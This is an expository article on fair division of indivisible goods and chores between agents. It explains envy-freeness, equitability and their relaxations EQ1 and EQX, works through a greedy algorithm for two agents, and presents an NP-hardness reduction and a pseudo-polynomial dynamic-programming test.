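# Fair allocation when agents disagree about which items are good: what can be computed for two agents and what is open for more

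## Items that one agent wants and another does not

Fair division is the study of how to split resources or duties among several parties, called agents, so that the result meets a precise standard of fairness. *Mixed Fair Division* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) traces the field back to the work of Hugo Steinhaus in 1948. Much of the early theory concerns things that can be cut at any point, such as land or time, which it represents as a cake. A newer branch, mostly from the last two decades, deals with indivisible items, such as a piano, a seat on a course or a Sunday shift, each of which must go whole to a single agent.

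Most results on indivisible items assume either that everybody wants every item or that nobody wants any. Everyday divisions are often less tidy. Aziz, Caragiannis and colleagues (2018), in *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores*, start from a group of students who share out coursework, where one student enjoys a mathematical problem and another finds it torture. Two people who set up house together meet the same difficulty. Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide a piano, a desk, the cooking and the cleaning, and each can put a number on every item:

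| | Piano | Desk | Cooking | Cleaning | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 2 | 3 | −5 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | −3 | −2 | 6 |

An allocation divides all the items into bundles (sets of items), one for each agent, and a bundle may be empty. The valuations here are additive, meaning that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, so the last column adds up each row. An item is a good for an agent who values it positively and a chore for an agent who values it negatively. The piano and the desk are goods for both Ann and Ben, and the cleaning is a chore for both, though they disagree about how much each matters. The cooking is a good for Ann and a chore for Ben, which makes it a subjective item. Valuations are subjective when there is at least one such item, and objective when every item is either a good for all agents or a chore for all agents. Without the cooking,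 Ann's and Ben's valuations would be objective.

### Two ideas of fairness

An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another's bundle by her own valuation. Write vᵢ for the valuation of agent i and Aᵢ for her bundle; the condition is then vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of agents i and j. An allocation is equitable if all agents value their own bundles equally, that is, vᵢ(Aᵢ) = vⱼ(Aⱼ). Five of the sixteen ways to divide Ann and Ben's list show how far the two conditions can part:

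| Ann's bundle | Ben's bundle | Ann's value of her bundle / of his | Ben's value of his bundle / of hers | Envy-free | Equitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| desk, cooking | piano, cleaning | 5 / 1 | 5 / 1 | yes | yes |
| cooking | piano, desk, cleaning | 3 / 3 | 9 / −3 | yes | no |
| desk | piano, cooking, cleaning | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 | no | yes |
| piano, cooking | desk, cleaning | 9 / −3 | 2 / 4 | no | no |
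| everything | nothing | 6 / 0 | 0 / 6 | no | no |

To check for envy, compare the two numbers inside one person's cell. To check for equitability, compare the first number in Ann's cell with the first in Ben's. When Ann takes only the cooking, Ben ends up three times as well off as she does, and still neither would gain by swapping. When she takes only the desk, they are equally well off at 2, and each would rather have the other's bundle. (If they did swap, both would rise to 4, so the original division is not Pareto optimal: another allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off.)

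Suppose two agents with additive valuations both value the full set of items at T, and an equitable allocation gives each of them x. Each values the other's bundle at T − x, so the allocation is envy-free exactly when x is at least T/2. Here T/2 is 3, so the equitable allocation that gives each agent 5 is envy-free and the one that gives each agent 2 is not.

The weak point of equitability is that it assumes different agents' numbers measure satisfaction on the same scale. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*, point out that multiplying one agent's numbers by a constant preserves envy-freeness but can destroy equitability. If Ben counts in units a tenth the size, his preferences stay the same, but the division worth 5 to each agent becomes worth 5 to Ann and 50 to Ben.

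The case for equitability is mainly practical. *Nearly Equitable Allocations Beyond Additivity and Monotonicity* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people tended to prefer equitable divisions to others, and notes that most American states divide a divorcing couple's property by "equitable distribution", which weighs each spouse's needs and job prospects. This legal standard is much looser than the mathematical one, so it supports the general idea but not the exact definition. Equitability is also easier to check than envy-freeness, because it requires only each agent's value for her own bundle. The two notions coincide when all agents have identical valuations.

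When items are indivisible, neither notion can be guaranteed. If there is only one item and both agents value it at 1, the agent who gets it has 1 and the other has 0 and is envious. Barman and colleagues add that no multiplicative approximation can be guaranteed either, since 0 is less than any positive fraction of 1.

Now suppose the single item is subjective, worth 1 to Ann and −1 to Ben. Giving it to Ann is envy-free, because she wants it and Ben does not. Equitability still fails, because Ann's value is 1 and Ben's is 0 if she takes the item, while hers is 0 and his is −1 if he takes it.

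### Fairness up to one item

Exact fairness can be impossible even with a single item, so the usual remedy is to allow envy that would disappear if one item were removed. The removal is only hypothetical. An allocation is envy-free up to one item (EF1) if, whenever agent i envies agent j, removing some single item would end the envy. That item can be one in j's bundle that i considers a good or one in i's own bundle that i considers a chore. The stronger notion, EFX, requires that removing any one such item would end the envy, even the least valuable good or the mildest chore.

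EQ1 and EQX apply the same idea to equitability. *On Almost Fair and Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Items for Non-monotone Valuations* (Bilò, Loebl and Vinci, 2025) defines them by replacing i's value for j's bundle in the envy definition with j's own value for it. In an EQ1 allocation, whenever one agent gets less value than another, removing some single item closes the gap. In an EQX allocation, removing any good from the better-off agent's bundle closes it, and so does removing any chore from the worse-off agent's.

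Giving Ann everything is EF1 and EQ1 but neither EFX nor EQX. Ben gets nothing, so his bundle is worth 0. Without the piano, Ann's bundle is worth −1 to Ben and 0 to Ann. Neither value exceeds 0, so EF1 and EQ1 hold. Without the desk, her bundle is worth 2 to Ben and 4 to Ann. Both values exceed 0, so EFX and EQX fail.

The division in which Ann has the piano and the cooking is EFX but not EQ1. Ben values his own bundle at 2 and Ann's at 4, so he envies her. The piano is the only item in her bundle that he considers a good, and without it he values her bundle at −3. Removing the cleaning from his own bundle raises its value to 4. Either removal ends his envy, as EFX requires. EQ1 fails because Ann values her own bundle at 9. Removing any one item from it leaves her with at least 3, still more than Ben's 2, and removing the cleaning from Ben's bundle raises him only to 4. The two tests treat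 the cooking differently because Ben's envy depends on his own opinion of it, while EQ1 uses Ann's. This difference disappears when everybody agrees on which items are goods.

An EQX allocation can have a larger gap between the agents' values than an allocation that fails EQ1. Barman and colleagues give an instance with 103 items, each worth 100 to the first agent and 1 to the second. Giving the first agent one item and the second agent 102 produces values of 100 and 102. This is not EQ1, because removing one item from the second agent's bundle still leaves her with 101. The EQX division gives the first agent two items and the second agent 101, for values of 200 and 101.

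Definitions must specify how to treat items worth exactly zero. Liu and colleagues describe an agent who holds an item she values at 1 and envies a bundle of two items that she values at 0 and 2. Removing the item worth 2 ends her envy, but removing the item worth 0 does not. They use EFX for the version that exempts zero-valued items and EFX₀ for the version that includes them. Barman and colleagues adopt the stricter version for equitability, counting a zero-valued item as a good when they define EQX.

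### Agreeing about the total

Equitability depends on the scale of each agent's values, so theorists often assume that all agents use the same scale. Hosseini and Sethia (2025), in *Equitable Allocation for Mixtures of Goods and Chores*, show what can happen otherwise with a two-item example. Alice values each item at −1 and Bob values each at 1. If Bob takes both, he has 2 and Alice has 0, and removing one item still leaves him with 1 and her with 0. The other divisions also fail, so no allocation is EQ1. The paper attributes this to the agents' disagreement over the grand bundle, the set of all items, which is worth −2 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Giving both items to Bob is still envy-free.

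Valuations are normalized if all agents give the same value to the full set of items. They are type-normalized if all agents also have the same total for their goods and the same total for their chores. Ann and Ben satisfy both conditions, since each has goods that add up to 11 and chores that add up to −5. Another pair of agents from Hosseini and Sethia's paper satisfies only the first. One agent values two items at 10 and −15 and the other values them at −2 and −3, so both totals are −5, but the second agent has no goods.

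If both agents value the grand bundle positively, rescaling one agent's values makes the totals match, though it changes which allocations count as equitable. No positive factor turns Alice's total of −2 into Bob's total of 2. Type-normalization excludes more cases than equal totals do, because rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the values of an agent's goods and chores. *The Landscape of Almost Equitable Allocations* (Hosseini, Sethia and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption than either, that all agents agree on the sign of the grand bundle's value.

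### What "doubly monotone" means

Under doubly monotone valuations, each agent divides the items into goods, which never lower her value whatever else she holds, and chores, which never raise it. The size of an item's effect may depend on the rest of her bundle, but whether it is a good or a chore does not. A second desk can therefore add less value than the first, which additive valuations do not allow.

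Aziz and colleagues define a separate partition of the items for each agent, and *On Approximate Envy-Freeness for Indivisible Chores and Mixed Resources* (Bhaskar, Sricharan and Vaish, 2020) states that two agents may sort the same item in opposite ways. Hosseini and Sethia nevertheless remark, citing Bhaskar and colleagues, that others have studied objective valuations "under the name of doubly monotone valuations". Bilò and colleagues similarly describe earlier EF1 theorems as results for objective valuations. Every additive valuation is doubly monotone, even when items are subjective, so a theorem for doubly monotone valuations covers Ann and Ben. A reader misled by this slip into taking the term to mean "objective" would conclude that it does not.

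### Whether a fair allocation exists, and how long it takes to find

For any fairness notion and class of valuations, we can ask whether a fair allocation always exists and, separately, whether an algorithm can quickly find one or determine that none exists.

An algorithm solves a problem "quickly" if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Here that length depends on the number of agents, the number of items and the number of digits in the values. Trying every allocation is far slower, because with two agents each additional item doubles the number of allocations. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody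 has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

Hardness proofs for two agents usually reduce from Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 can be split this way, since 7 + 8 = 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. The list 3, 3, 3, 5 cannot, because its total is 14 and no subset adds up to 7.

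Each integer can be treated as an item that two agents value identically. An envy-free allocation, or equivalently an equitable one, must then give each agent exactly half the total value. A method that always decides whether such an allocation exists would therefore solve Partition. This argument, called a reduction, shows that deciding whether an exactly fair allocation exists is at least as hard as Partition.

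Partition is only weakly NP-hard, meaning that it is hard when the numbers are large. One method goes through the integers one at a time and lists the sums reachable so far. Starting from 0, the integer 4 gives the list 0, 4; the integer 5 extends it to 0, 4, 5, 9; and the integer 6 adds 6, 10, 11 and 15, which include the target. The list never has more entries than the total of the integers plus one, so the method is fast when that total is small.

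That is pseudo-polynomial time, which means polynomial in the number of items and in the size of the numbers, not in their number of digits. For example, a hundred integers of fifty digits each fit on a couple of pages, but a table with one cell for every sum up to their total could need around 10⁵² cells.

Some problems do not have even a pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P equals NP. One is 3-Partition, the problem of deciding whether 3r given integers can be split into r triples of equal sum. For example, 27, 30, 33, 34, 36 and 40 can be split this way, since 27 + 33 + 40 and 30 + 34 + 36 both equal 100. 3-Partition is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. Hardness proofs in fair division typically use it when the number of agents is part of the input, with one agent for each triple.

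Deciding whether an exactly fair allocation exists can be hard even when a relaxed version of fairness can be achieved in polynomial time. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores* (2020) proves that deciding whether an exactly equitable allocation of chores exists is strongly NP-complete even for identical valuations, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm that always produces an EQX allocation. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that deciding whether an envy-free allocation of chores exists is strongly NP-complete even when every value is 0 or −1, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for EF1.

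An allocation that is guaranteed to exist may still be slow to find. Barman and colleagues prove that when all items are goods, an EQX allocation exists for any valuations, additive or not. They also cite an earlier result by Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden that, for two agents with identical valuations and diminishing returns, an algorithm that learns values by querying one bundle at a time may need exponentially many queries to find an EFX allocation. Such an allocation always exists, and because the valuations are identical, it is also EQX.

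## EQX for two agents who agree on which items are goods

Barman and colleagues proved that when two agents have additive valuations and agree on which items are goods and which are chores, an EQX allocation always exists and a short algorithm finds one in polynomial time. The agents may assign different values to the same item, and their total values need not match. An efficient method already existed for agents with identical additive valuations. Such a method extends easily to two agents with different valuations when fairness is defined by envy, but the same extension fails for equitability.

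### Why "I cut, you choose" does not equalize

The extension is cut-and-choose, in which one agent, the cutter, splits the items into two bundles and the other takes the one she prefers. A careful cutter makes the bundles as nearly equal as she can by her own valuation, because she does not know which one she will get. This is enough to control envy, but equitability compares the cutter's value with the chooser's, and neither agent makes that comparison.

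*Better Ways to Cut a Cake* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2007) gives the example of a cake that is vanilla on the left half and chocolate on the right. One person likes vanilla twice as much as chocolate, and the other likes them equally. If the vanilla lover cuts, she cuts three-eighths of the way along, where both pieces are worth 1/2 to her. The other person takes the right-hand piece, worth 5/8 to him. If they swap roles, he cuts in the middle and keeps 1/2, while she takes all the vanilla, worth 2/3 to her. A cut at three-sevenths would give each of them 4/7, but finding it requires both people's valuations.

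With indivisible items, the gap can be too large to satisfy even the "up to one item" relaxation. Suppose agent 1 values each of eight items at 1, while agent 2 values four of them at 2 and the other four at 0. Both agents value the whole set at 8.

- If agent 1 cuts, she may put agent 2's four favourites together, since her own values give her no reason to separate them. Agent 2 takes that bundle and has 8 against agent 1's 4. Removing one item still leaves agent 2 with 6.
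- If agent 2 cuts, she may put two favourites in each bundle and add the four other items to one of them. Agent 1 takes the bundle of six, worth 6 to her, and agent 2 has 4. Removing one item still leaves agent 1 with 5.

Both divisions are envy-free, but neither is EQ1. There is an EQX division in which agent 2 takes three of her favourites and agent 1 takes the other five items, for values of 6 and 5.

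In their paper on combining envy-freeness with equitability, Hosseini and colleagues prove that when two agents assign the same total value to a set of goods, some allocation is both EFX and EQX. For chores, they give an instance with equal totals in which no allocation is both. Any method that always produces an EFX allocation, however it divides the items, therefore fails EQX on that instance.

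### The two-way greedy algorithm

The algorithm of Barman and colleagues uses both agents' values from the start. It begins with two empty bundles and repeats these steps until no items remain:

1. Compare the agents' values for their own bundles to see who is currently richer and who is poorer. A tie can go either way.
2. Find the remaining good that the poorer agent values most and the remaining chore that the richer agent dislikes most.
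3. Compare the two in absolute value. If the good is larger, the poorer agent gets it. Otherwise the richer agent gets the chore. If only goods or only chores remain, there is nothing to compare, and the one candidate goes to its agent.

The algorithm therefore gives goods only to the agent who is behind and chores only to the agent who is ahead. Each round permanently assigns one item, so there are as many rounds as items, and each round needs only a scan of the remaining items.

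Take two goods and two chores with these values:

| | g1 | g2 | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Both agents start at 0. If the tie makes agent 1 the richer, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Round | Poorer agent | Her best remaining good | Richer agent's worst remaining chore | Item placed | Values of agents 1 and 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
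| 1 | agent 2 | g2, worth 5 | c1, worth −4 | g2 to agent 2 | 0 and 5 |
| 2 | agent 1 | g1, worth 6 | c1 or c2, worth −2 | g1 to agent 1 | 6 and 5 |
| 3 | agent 2 | none | c1, worth −4 | c1 to agent 1 | 2 and 5 |
| 4 | agent 1 | none | c2, worth −2 | c2 to agent 2 | 2 and 3 |

Agent 1 ends with g1 and c1, worth 2, and agent 2 with g2 and c2, worth 3. Removing the only good, g2, from agent 2's richer bundle leaves −2, which is no more than agent 1's 2. Removing the only chore, c1, from agent 1's poorer bundle leaves 6, which is at least agent 2's 3. The allocation is therefore EQX. Breaking the first tie the other way leads to the same allocation here.

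### Why EQX holds after every round

The proof is by induction. Two empty bundles are trivially EQX, so it is enough to show that no round can break the property.

Let d be the gap between the agents' values, and let the size of an item be its absolute value to the agent who holds it. Removing a good from the richer agent's bundle lowers that agent's value by the good's size, and removing a chore from the poorer agent's bundle raises that agent's value by the chore's size. Either removal closes the gap if and only if the item has size at least d. An allocation is therefore EQX if and only if every good in the richer agent's bundle and every chore in the poorer agent's bundle has size at least d.

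The proof uses the fact that item sizes never increase across the rounds in which the same agent is poorer. When agent 2 is poorer, the algorithm takes the largest number from a list of agent 2's values for the remaining goods and the absolute values that agent 1 gives the remaining chores. Items leave this list but never join it, so its largest number never increases. In the example, agent 2 is poorer in rounds 1 and 3, with sizes 5 and 4, and agent 1 is poorer in rounds 2 and 4, with sizes 6 and 2. Sizes can increase between rounds in which different agents are poorer, as they do from round 1 to round 2.

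Now take any round, let p be the poorer agent and r the richer, and let s be the size of the item that the algorithm places. All of p's goods and all of r's chores come from rounds in which p was poorer, because goods go only to the poorer agent and chores only to the richer. By the fact above, each of these items has size at least s. The paper divides the round into four cases:

- **p receives a good and does not overtake r.** The gap shrinks from d to d − s. EQX still depends on r's goods and p's chores. Neither set has changed, and every item in them already had size at least d.
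- **p receives a good and overtakes r.** The gap is now s − d in the other direction, which is at most s. EQX now depends on p's goods and r's chores, all of size at least s.
- **r receives a chore and stays ahead of p.** The gap again shrinks to d − s, and EQX depends on the same items as before.
- **r receives a chore and falls level with p or below her.** The new gap is s − d, and EQX depends on p's goods and r's chores. The new chore has size s and the others have size at least s.

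EQX therefore holds after every round, including the last. The argument does not assume that goods are worth more than 0, so the result also holds for the stricter version of EQX that counts zero-valued goods.

The proof also makes no use of the agents' totals. Suppose there is one good, worth 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, and one chore, worth −5 and −2. The whole set is worth −4 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, so even the signs of their totals differ. If the algorithm breaks the opening tie by treating agent 1 as the richer, she receives the chore, falls behind, and then receives the good, and the final values are −4 and 0. If it treats agent 2 as the richer, she receives both items, and the final values are 0 and 2. Both allocations are EQX, but the second is better for both agents. The algorithm guarantees a small gap between the agents' values, but it can choose an allocation that is worse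 for both.

### Where the proof uses agreement

Each round needs an item that can move the agents' values towards each other. If the agents agree on which items are goods, any remaining item works, because a good can go to the agent with the lower value and a chore to the agent with the higher value.

A subjective item may be useless for this purpose. In the earlier example, the cooking is worth 3 to Ann and −3 to Ben. We can set it aside and run the algorithm on the piano, the desk and the cleaning, treating Ben as the poorer at the start. Ben gets the piano and the cleaning, worth 5 to him, and Ann gets the desk, worth 2 to her. Giving Ann the cooking then brings her to 5 as well.

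That works only because Ann was behind. If she had been ahead, giving her the cooking would have raised her value by 3 and giving it to Ben would have lowered his by 3, so either choice would have widened the gap.

The rest of the proof works even when agents disagree about which items are goods. The list of useful items for each poorer agent still only shrinks, so the comparison of sizes still holds, and every partial allocation is EQX for as long as the algorithm can continue. However, the algorithm can get stuck when the only items left are ones that the richer agent wants and the poorer agent does not.

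### EQX* and what it gives up

A simpler approach is to allocate all the goods first and then all the chores. Hosseini and Sethia use this order to obtain EQ1 for objective valuations, and they note that it can fail to achieve EQX even when the agents' valuations are identical.

Placing a tiny item early can break EQX, because a large gap can still open up later. Suppose two agents both value one good at 1 and three chores at −5, −3 and −3. Agent 1 gets the good, and then each chore, worst first, goes to whoever is ahead. Agent 1 takes the worst chore and falls to −4. Agent 2 takes the next one and falls to −3, but she is still ahead, so she takes the last one too and ends at −6. Removing the good from agent 1's bundle leaves her at −5, still above −6, so the allocation is not EQX. The two-way greedy algorithm leaves the good until last and gives both agents −5.

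The goods-first allocation does satisfy a weaker condition that Bilò and colleagues call EQX*, or "equitable up to any good or any chore". For two agents, it requires at least one of the following whenever there is a gap:

- the richer agent holds at least one good, and removing any one of her goods closes the gap;
- the poorer agent holds at least one chore, and removing any one of her chores closes the gap.

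In the instance above, removing either chore from agent 2's bundle raises her value from −6 to −3, above agent 1's −4, so the chore condition holds. With more than two agents, each agent must meet one of the two conditions against every agent whose value is higher than hers. She cannot rely on the goods condition against some agents and the chore condition against others, but different agents may rely on different conditions.

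Where both kinds of item are present, EQX requires both kinds of removal to close the gap. EQX* requires only one, so the other kind of item no longer limits the gap. If the three chores are worth −500, −300 and −300 and the good is still worth 1, the goods-first order ends at −499 and −600. The gap of 101 is smaller than either of agent 2's chores, so EQX* holds, but the gap is about a hundred times the value of the good. The two notions coincide when all items are goods or all are chores.

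An EQX* allocation exists for any number of agents with objective valuations, even if the valuations are not additive. Bilò and colleagues prove this with a local search that starts by giving everything to agent 1. If she values the whole set at 0, the allocation is already equitable because every agent has value 0. If she values it positively, the algorithm looks for a good whose owner would still be better off than the worst-off agent after losing it, and moves that good to the worst-off agent, repeating until no such good remains. If she values the whole set negatively, the algorithm moves chores to the best-off agent in the same way.

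The search ends because it can never return to an earlier allocation. Each move of a good raises the lowest value that any agent has, or leaves it the same and reduces the number of agents at that value, or leaves both the same and gives those agents one more item. A mirror-image argument about the highest value covers the chores. The number of moves can grow with the size of the values, so the running time is pseudo-polynomial.

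This search does not guarantee EQX because it moves only one kind of item. When agent 1 values the whole set positively, she keeps every chore, however small, and the algorithm compensates her only with goods.

For additive valuations, a goods-first algorithm finds an EQX* allocation in polynomial time. At each step, the poorest agent takes the remaining good she values most. Once the goods run out, the richest agent at each step takes the remaining chore she dislikes most. Bilò and colleagues left open whether full EQX allocations always exist for three or more agents with objective valuations, even additive ones.

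## EQX for two agents who disagree

Two agents who disagree about which items are goods may have no EQX allocation at all. Barman and colleagues prove this with three items:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | −1 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent 2 | −1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Both agents like x3 equally. Agent 1 slightly likes x1 and slightly dislikes x2, and agent 2 does the opposite. Both value the whole set at 100, so the valuations are normalized. They are also type-normalized, since each agent's goods add up to 101 and her chores to −1. So the usual assumptions about a common scale do not guarantee that an EQX allocation exists.

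### Why every allocation fails

There are eight ways to divide the items. Swapping the names of the two agents and of x1 and x2 leaves the instance unchanged, so it is enough to check the four allocations in which agent 1 has x3. Agent 1 has the higher utility in all four, so checking EQX means removing each of her goods and each of agent 2's chores, one at a time.

| Agent 1's bundle | Agent 2's bundle | Values of agents 1 and 2 | A removal that fails | Values after it |
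|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1, x2 | 100 and 0 | x1, agent 2's chore | 100 and 1 |
| x1, x3 | x2 | 101 and 1 | x1, agent 1's good | 100 and 1 |
| x2, x3 | x1 | 99 and −1 | x1, agent 2's chore | 99 and 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | nothing | 100 and 0 | x1, agent 1's good | 99 and 0 |

Removing x3 would close the gap in every row, so all eight allocations are EQ1 though none is EQX. EQ1 is much easier to satisfy in general. Hosseini and colleagues prove that two agents who agree on the sign of the grand bundle's value always have an EQ1 allocation.

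### How a subjective item blocks progress

The gap is exactly 100 in all four rows. The explanation uses agent 1's lead, which is her value for her own bundle minus agent 2's value for agent 2's bundle. The lead is negative when agent 1 is behind.

An objective item raises or lowers agent 1's lead depending on who gets it. But x1 raises the lead by 1 whoever gets it, because it either adds 1 to agent 1's value or subtracts 1 from agent 2's. Similarly, x2 always lowers the lead by 1. These two effects cancel, so the lead is 100 if agent 1 gets x3 and −100 if agent 2 gets it.

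A subjective item is therefore useful only when the agent who wants it is behind, as Ann was when she took the cooking.

Such an item also limits the gap that EQX allows. Suppose agent 1 is richer in the final allocation. Then x1 is either a good in her bundle or a chore in the poorer agent's bundle. EQX applies in both cases, so the gap is at most 1, the absolute value of x1 to either agent. When agent 2 is richer, x2 imposes the same limit.

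EQX is easier to satisfy when items are objective. A small good does no harm in the poorer agent's bundle, nor a small chore in the richer agent's, because EQX doesn't test them there. But if the richer agent wants an item and the poorer agent doesn't, EQX tests that item in either bundle.

The two-way greedy algorithm runs into this obstacle directly. To run it here, count an item as a good or a chore according to the agent who would receive it. If the opening tie makes agent 1 the poorer, the algorithm runs as follows:

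| Round | Poorer agent's candidate | Richer agent's candidate | Item placed | Values of agents 1 and 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x3, worth 100 to agent 1 | x1, worth −1 to agent 2 | x3 to agent 1 | 100 and 0 |
| 2 | x2, worth 1 to agent 2 | x2, worth −1 to agent 1 | x2 to agent 1 | 99 and 0 |
| 3 | none | none | x1 remains | |

In round 2 the two candidates are the same item and have the same size, and the algorithm's rule for equal sizes gives the chore to the richer agent. The partial allocation is still EQX. Only x1 remains, and only agent 1, who is ahead, wants it. If she takes it, the values become 100 and 0. If agent 2 takes it, they become 99 and −1. Either way the gap grows from 99 to 100, but once x1 is allocated, EQX allows a gap of at most 1.

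Placing x1 earlier does not help. Suppose each agent first takes the small item she likes, so that both have 1. Whoever then receives x3 is 100 ahead and holds a good worth only 1, which violates EQX. For objective valuations, the algorithm avoids this problem by placing large items first. With a subjective item, that order can leave a small item until the end, when giving it to either agent violates EQX.

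At least in this instance, the trouble comes from weak disagreement. If x1 and x2 were worth 200 and −200 instead of 1 and −1, the gap would still be 100 in every allocation, but every item that EQX tests would be worth at least 100 in absolute value, so all eight allocations would be EQX. They would also all be EQX if x3 were worth only 1, because the gap would then be 1.

Hosseini and Sethia prove that if every value is 1 or −1 and the valuations are normalized, an EQX allocation exists for any number of agents, even with subjective items. For two agents, there is a short proof. Because the agents' total values are equal, agent 1 alone wants exactly as many items as agent 2 alone does. Giving each of these subjective items to the agent who wants it therefore adds the same value to both bundles. Each objective item changes the difference between the agents' values by 1 in whichever direction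 we choose, so the final difference can be 0 or 1. A difference of 1 satisfies EQX because every item has size 1.

### Deciding whether an EQX allocation exists

Some instances with subjective items have no EQX allocation. Barman and colleagues prove, by a reduction from Partition, that deciding whether an instance has an EQX allocation is NP-hard, even for two agents with normalized additive valuations.

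Given a list of positive integers a₁, …, a_M, the new instance consists of x1 and x2 with the values above and, for each aₖ, a good worth 2aₖ to both agents. The agents disagree about only two of the M + 2 items, each of size 1. The claim is that this instance has an EQX allocation exactly when the list splits into two groups with equal sums.

If the list splits evenly into two groups, agent 1 can receive the goods from one group together with x1 and x2, and agent 2 can receive the goods from the other. Since x1 and x2 add up to 0 for agent 1, each agent's value is the sum of the whole list. The allocation is equitable and therefore EQX.

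Conversely, suppose some allocation is EQX. Its gap is at most 1, because x1 limits the gap when agent 1 is ahead and x2 limits it when agent 2 is ahead.

The gap must also be an even number. There are three kinds of placement for x1 and x2:

- **One agent holds both.** They add 1 − 1 = 0 to her value and nothing to the other agent's.
- **Each agent holds the one she wants.** Both values rise by 1.
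- **Each agent holds the one she does not want.** Both values fall by 1.

In every case x1 and x2 change both agents' values by the same amount, so the gap between those values comes entirely from the other goods. These goods all have even values, so the gap is even. It is also at most 1, so it must be 0. The other goods therefore form two groups of equal value, and halving their values gives an equal split of the original list.

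Take the list 1, 2, 3, which splits evenly because 1 + 2 = 3, and the list 1, 2, 4, which does not because its sum is odd. The first list produces goods worth 2, 4 and 6, and the second produces goods worth 2, 4 and 8. The table gives the values of agents 1 and 2 for the most even division of each set of goods:

| Placement of x1 and x2 | List 1, 2, 3: agent 1 has the goods worth 2 and 4, agent 2 the good worth 6 | List 1, 2, 4: agent 1 has the good worth 8, agent 2 the goods worth 2 and 4 |
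|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 holds both | 6 and 6 | 8 and 6 |
| Each holds the one she wants | 7 and 7 | 9 and 7 |
| Each holds the one she does not want | 5 and 5 | 7 and 5 |

For the list 1, 2, 3, all three allocations are equitable. For the list 1, 2, 4, all three have a gap of 2. Removing x1 from its bundle reduces the gap only to 1, so they are not EQX. The other divisions of the goods have gaps of 6, 10 and 14, so they fail as well.

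The integers must be doubled because EQX would otherwise tolerate a gap of 1. For example, the list 1, 2 does not split evenly. If the goods were worth 1 and 2, agent 1 could take the good worth 2 and x1, for a value of 3, and agent 2 could take the good worth 1 and x2, for a value of 2. This allocation is EQX, so it would wrongly imply that the list splits evenly.

The problem is easy without x1 and x2, because the two-way greedy algorithm always finds an EQX allocation of the goods alone. For example, giving agent 1 the good worth 8 and agent 2 the goods worth 2 and 4 produces values of 8 and 6. This is EQX because removing the good worth 8 leaves agent 1 with nothing. The two small subjective items reduce the tolerated gap to 1, and doubling the integers then reduces it to 0. EQX therefore requires exact equitability, so deciding whether an EQX allocation exists is as hard as Partition.

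### A table that answers the question

The same paper gives an algorithm that decides in pseudo-polynomial time whether an EQX allocation exists. It uses dynamic programming, which builds up an answer from a table of smaller cases. Partition can be solved the same way with a list of reachable sums, but EQX requires a longer record.

To check an allocation for EQX, we need only six numbers. For agent 1 these are:

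- w₁, the value of her bundle;
- h₁, the value of her least valuable good;
- d₁, the value of her mildest chore.

The numbers w₂, h₂ and d₂ are defined the same way for agent 2. If agent 2 is richer, EQX requires w₂ − h₂ ≤ w₁ and w₁ − d₁ ≥ w₂. Since d₁ is negative, w₁ − d₁ is larger than w₁. If these inequalities hold for the least valuable good and the mildest chore, they hold for all the others.

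The algorithm puts the items in any order and builds a table with an entry for every combination of j, w₁, w₂, h₁, d₁, h₂ and d₂. The entry is 1 if some allocation of the first j items produces those six numbers, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm does not need to distinguish between allocations that produce the same six numbers, because any later items would affect them in the same way.

The table starts with the two ways to allocate the first item. Each later item j can go to either agent. If it goes to agent 1 and is a good worth v to her, her value w₁ rises by v, and h₁ becomes v if the item is worth less than her other goods. If it is a chore for her, w₁ falls, and d₁ changes if the item is milder than her other chores. The rules for agent 2 are the same. Whether an item counts as a good or a chore depends only on who receives it, so subjective items need no special treatment.

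One allocation of the three-item counterexample produces these entries:

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | h₁ | d₁ | h₂ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to agent 2 | 0 | −1 | none | none | none | −1 |
| x2 to agent 2 | 0 | 0 | none | none | 1 | −1 |
| x3 to agent 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | none | 1 | −1 |

Agent 1 ends with utility 100 and agent 2 with 0. Removing agent 1's least valuable good lowers her utility to 100 − 100 = 0, which passes the test. Removing agent 2's mildest chore raises agent 2's utility only to 0 − (−1) = 1, still below 100, so this entry fails. The other seven final entries also fail, so the algorithm reports that no EQX allocation exists.

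The preprint by Barman and colleagues uses 0 for the "none" entries, where a bundle has no good or no chore. Taken literally, this breaks the algorithm. An agent's first good, worth 5 for example, could never be recorded as her least valuable good, because the table would already contain the smaller number 0. The final check would also reject any unequal allocation in which the poorer agent has no chores, since subtracting 0 from her value doesn't close the gap. In addition, 0 can be the true value of a good, because they count an item worth 0 to an agent as a good for her. Using +∞ for a missing good and −∞ for a missing chore fixes these problems. Both tests then pass automatically when there is nothing to remove.

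### Why the problem is only weakly hard

Let m be the number of items and H the largest absolute value of any item to either agent. Each bundle is worth between −mH and mH, so w₁ and w₂ together have on the order of m²H² combinations. The numbers h₁, d₁, h₂ and d₂ each have about H possible values, so together they have on the order of H⁴ combinations. With m stages, the table has on the order of m³H⁶ entries.

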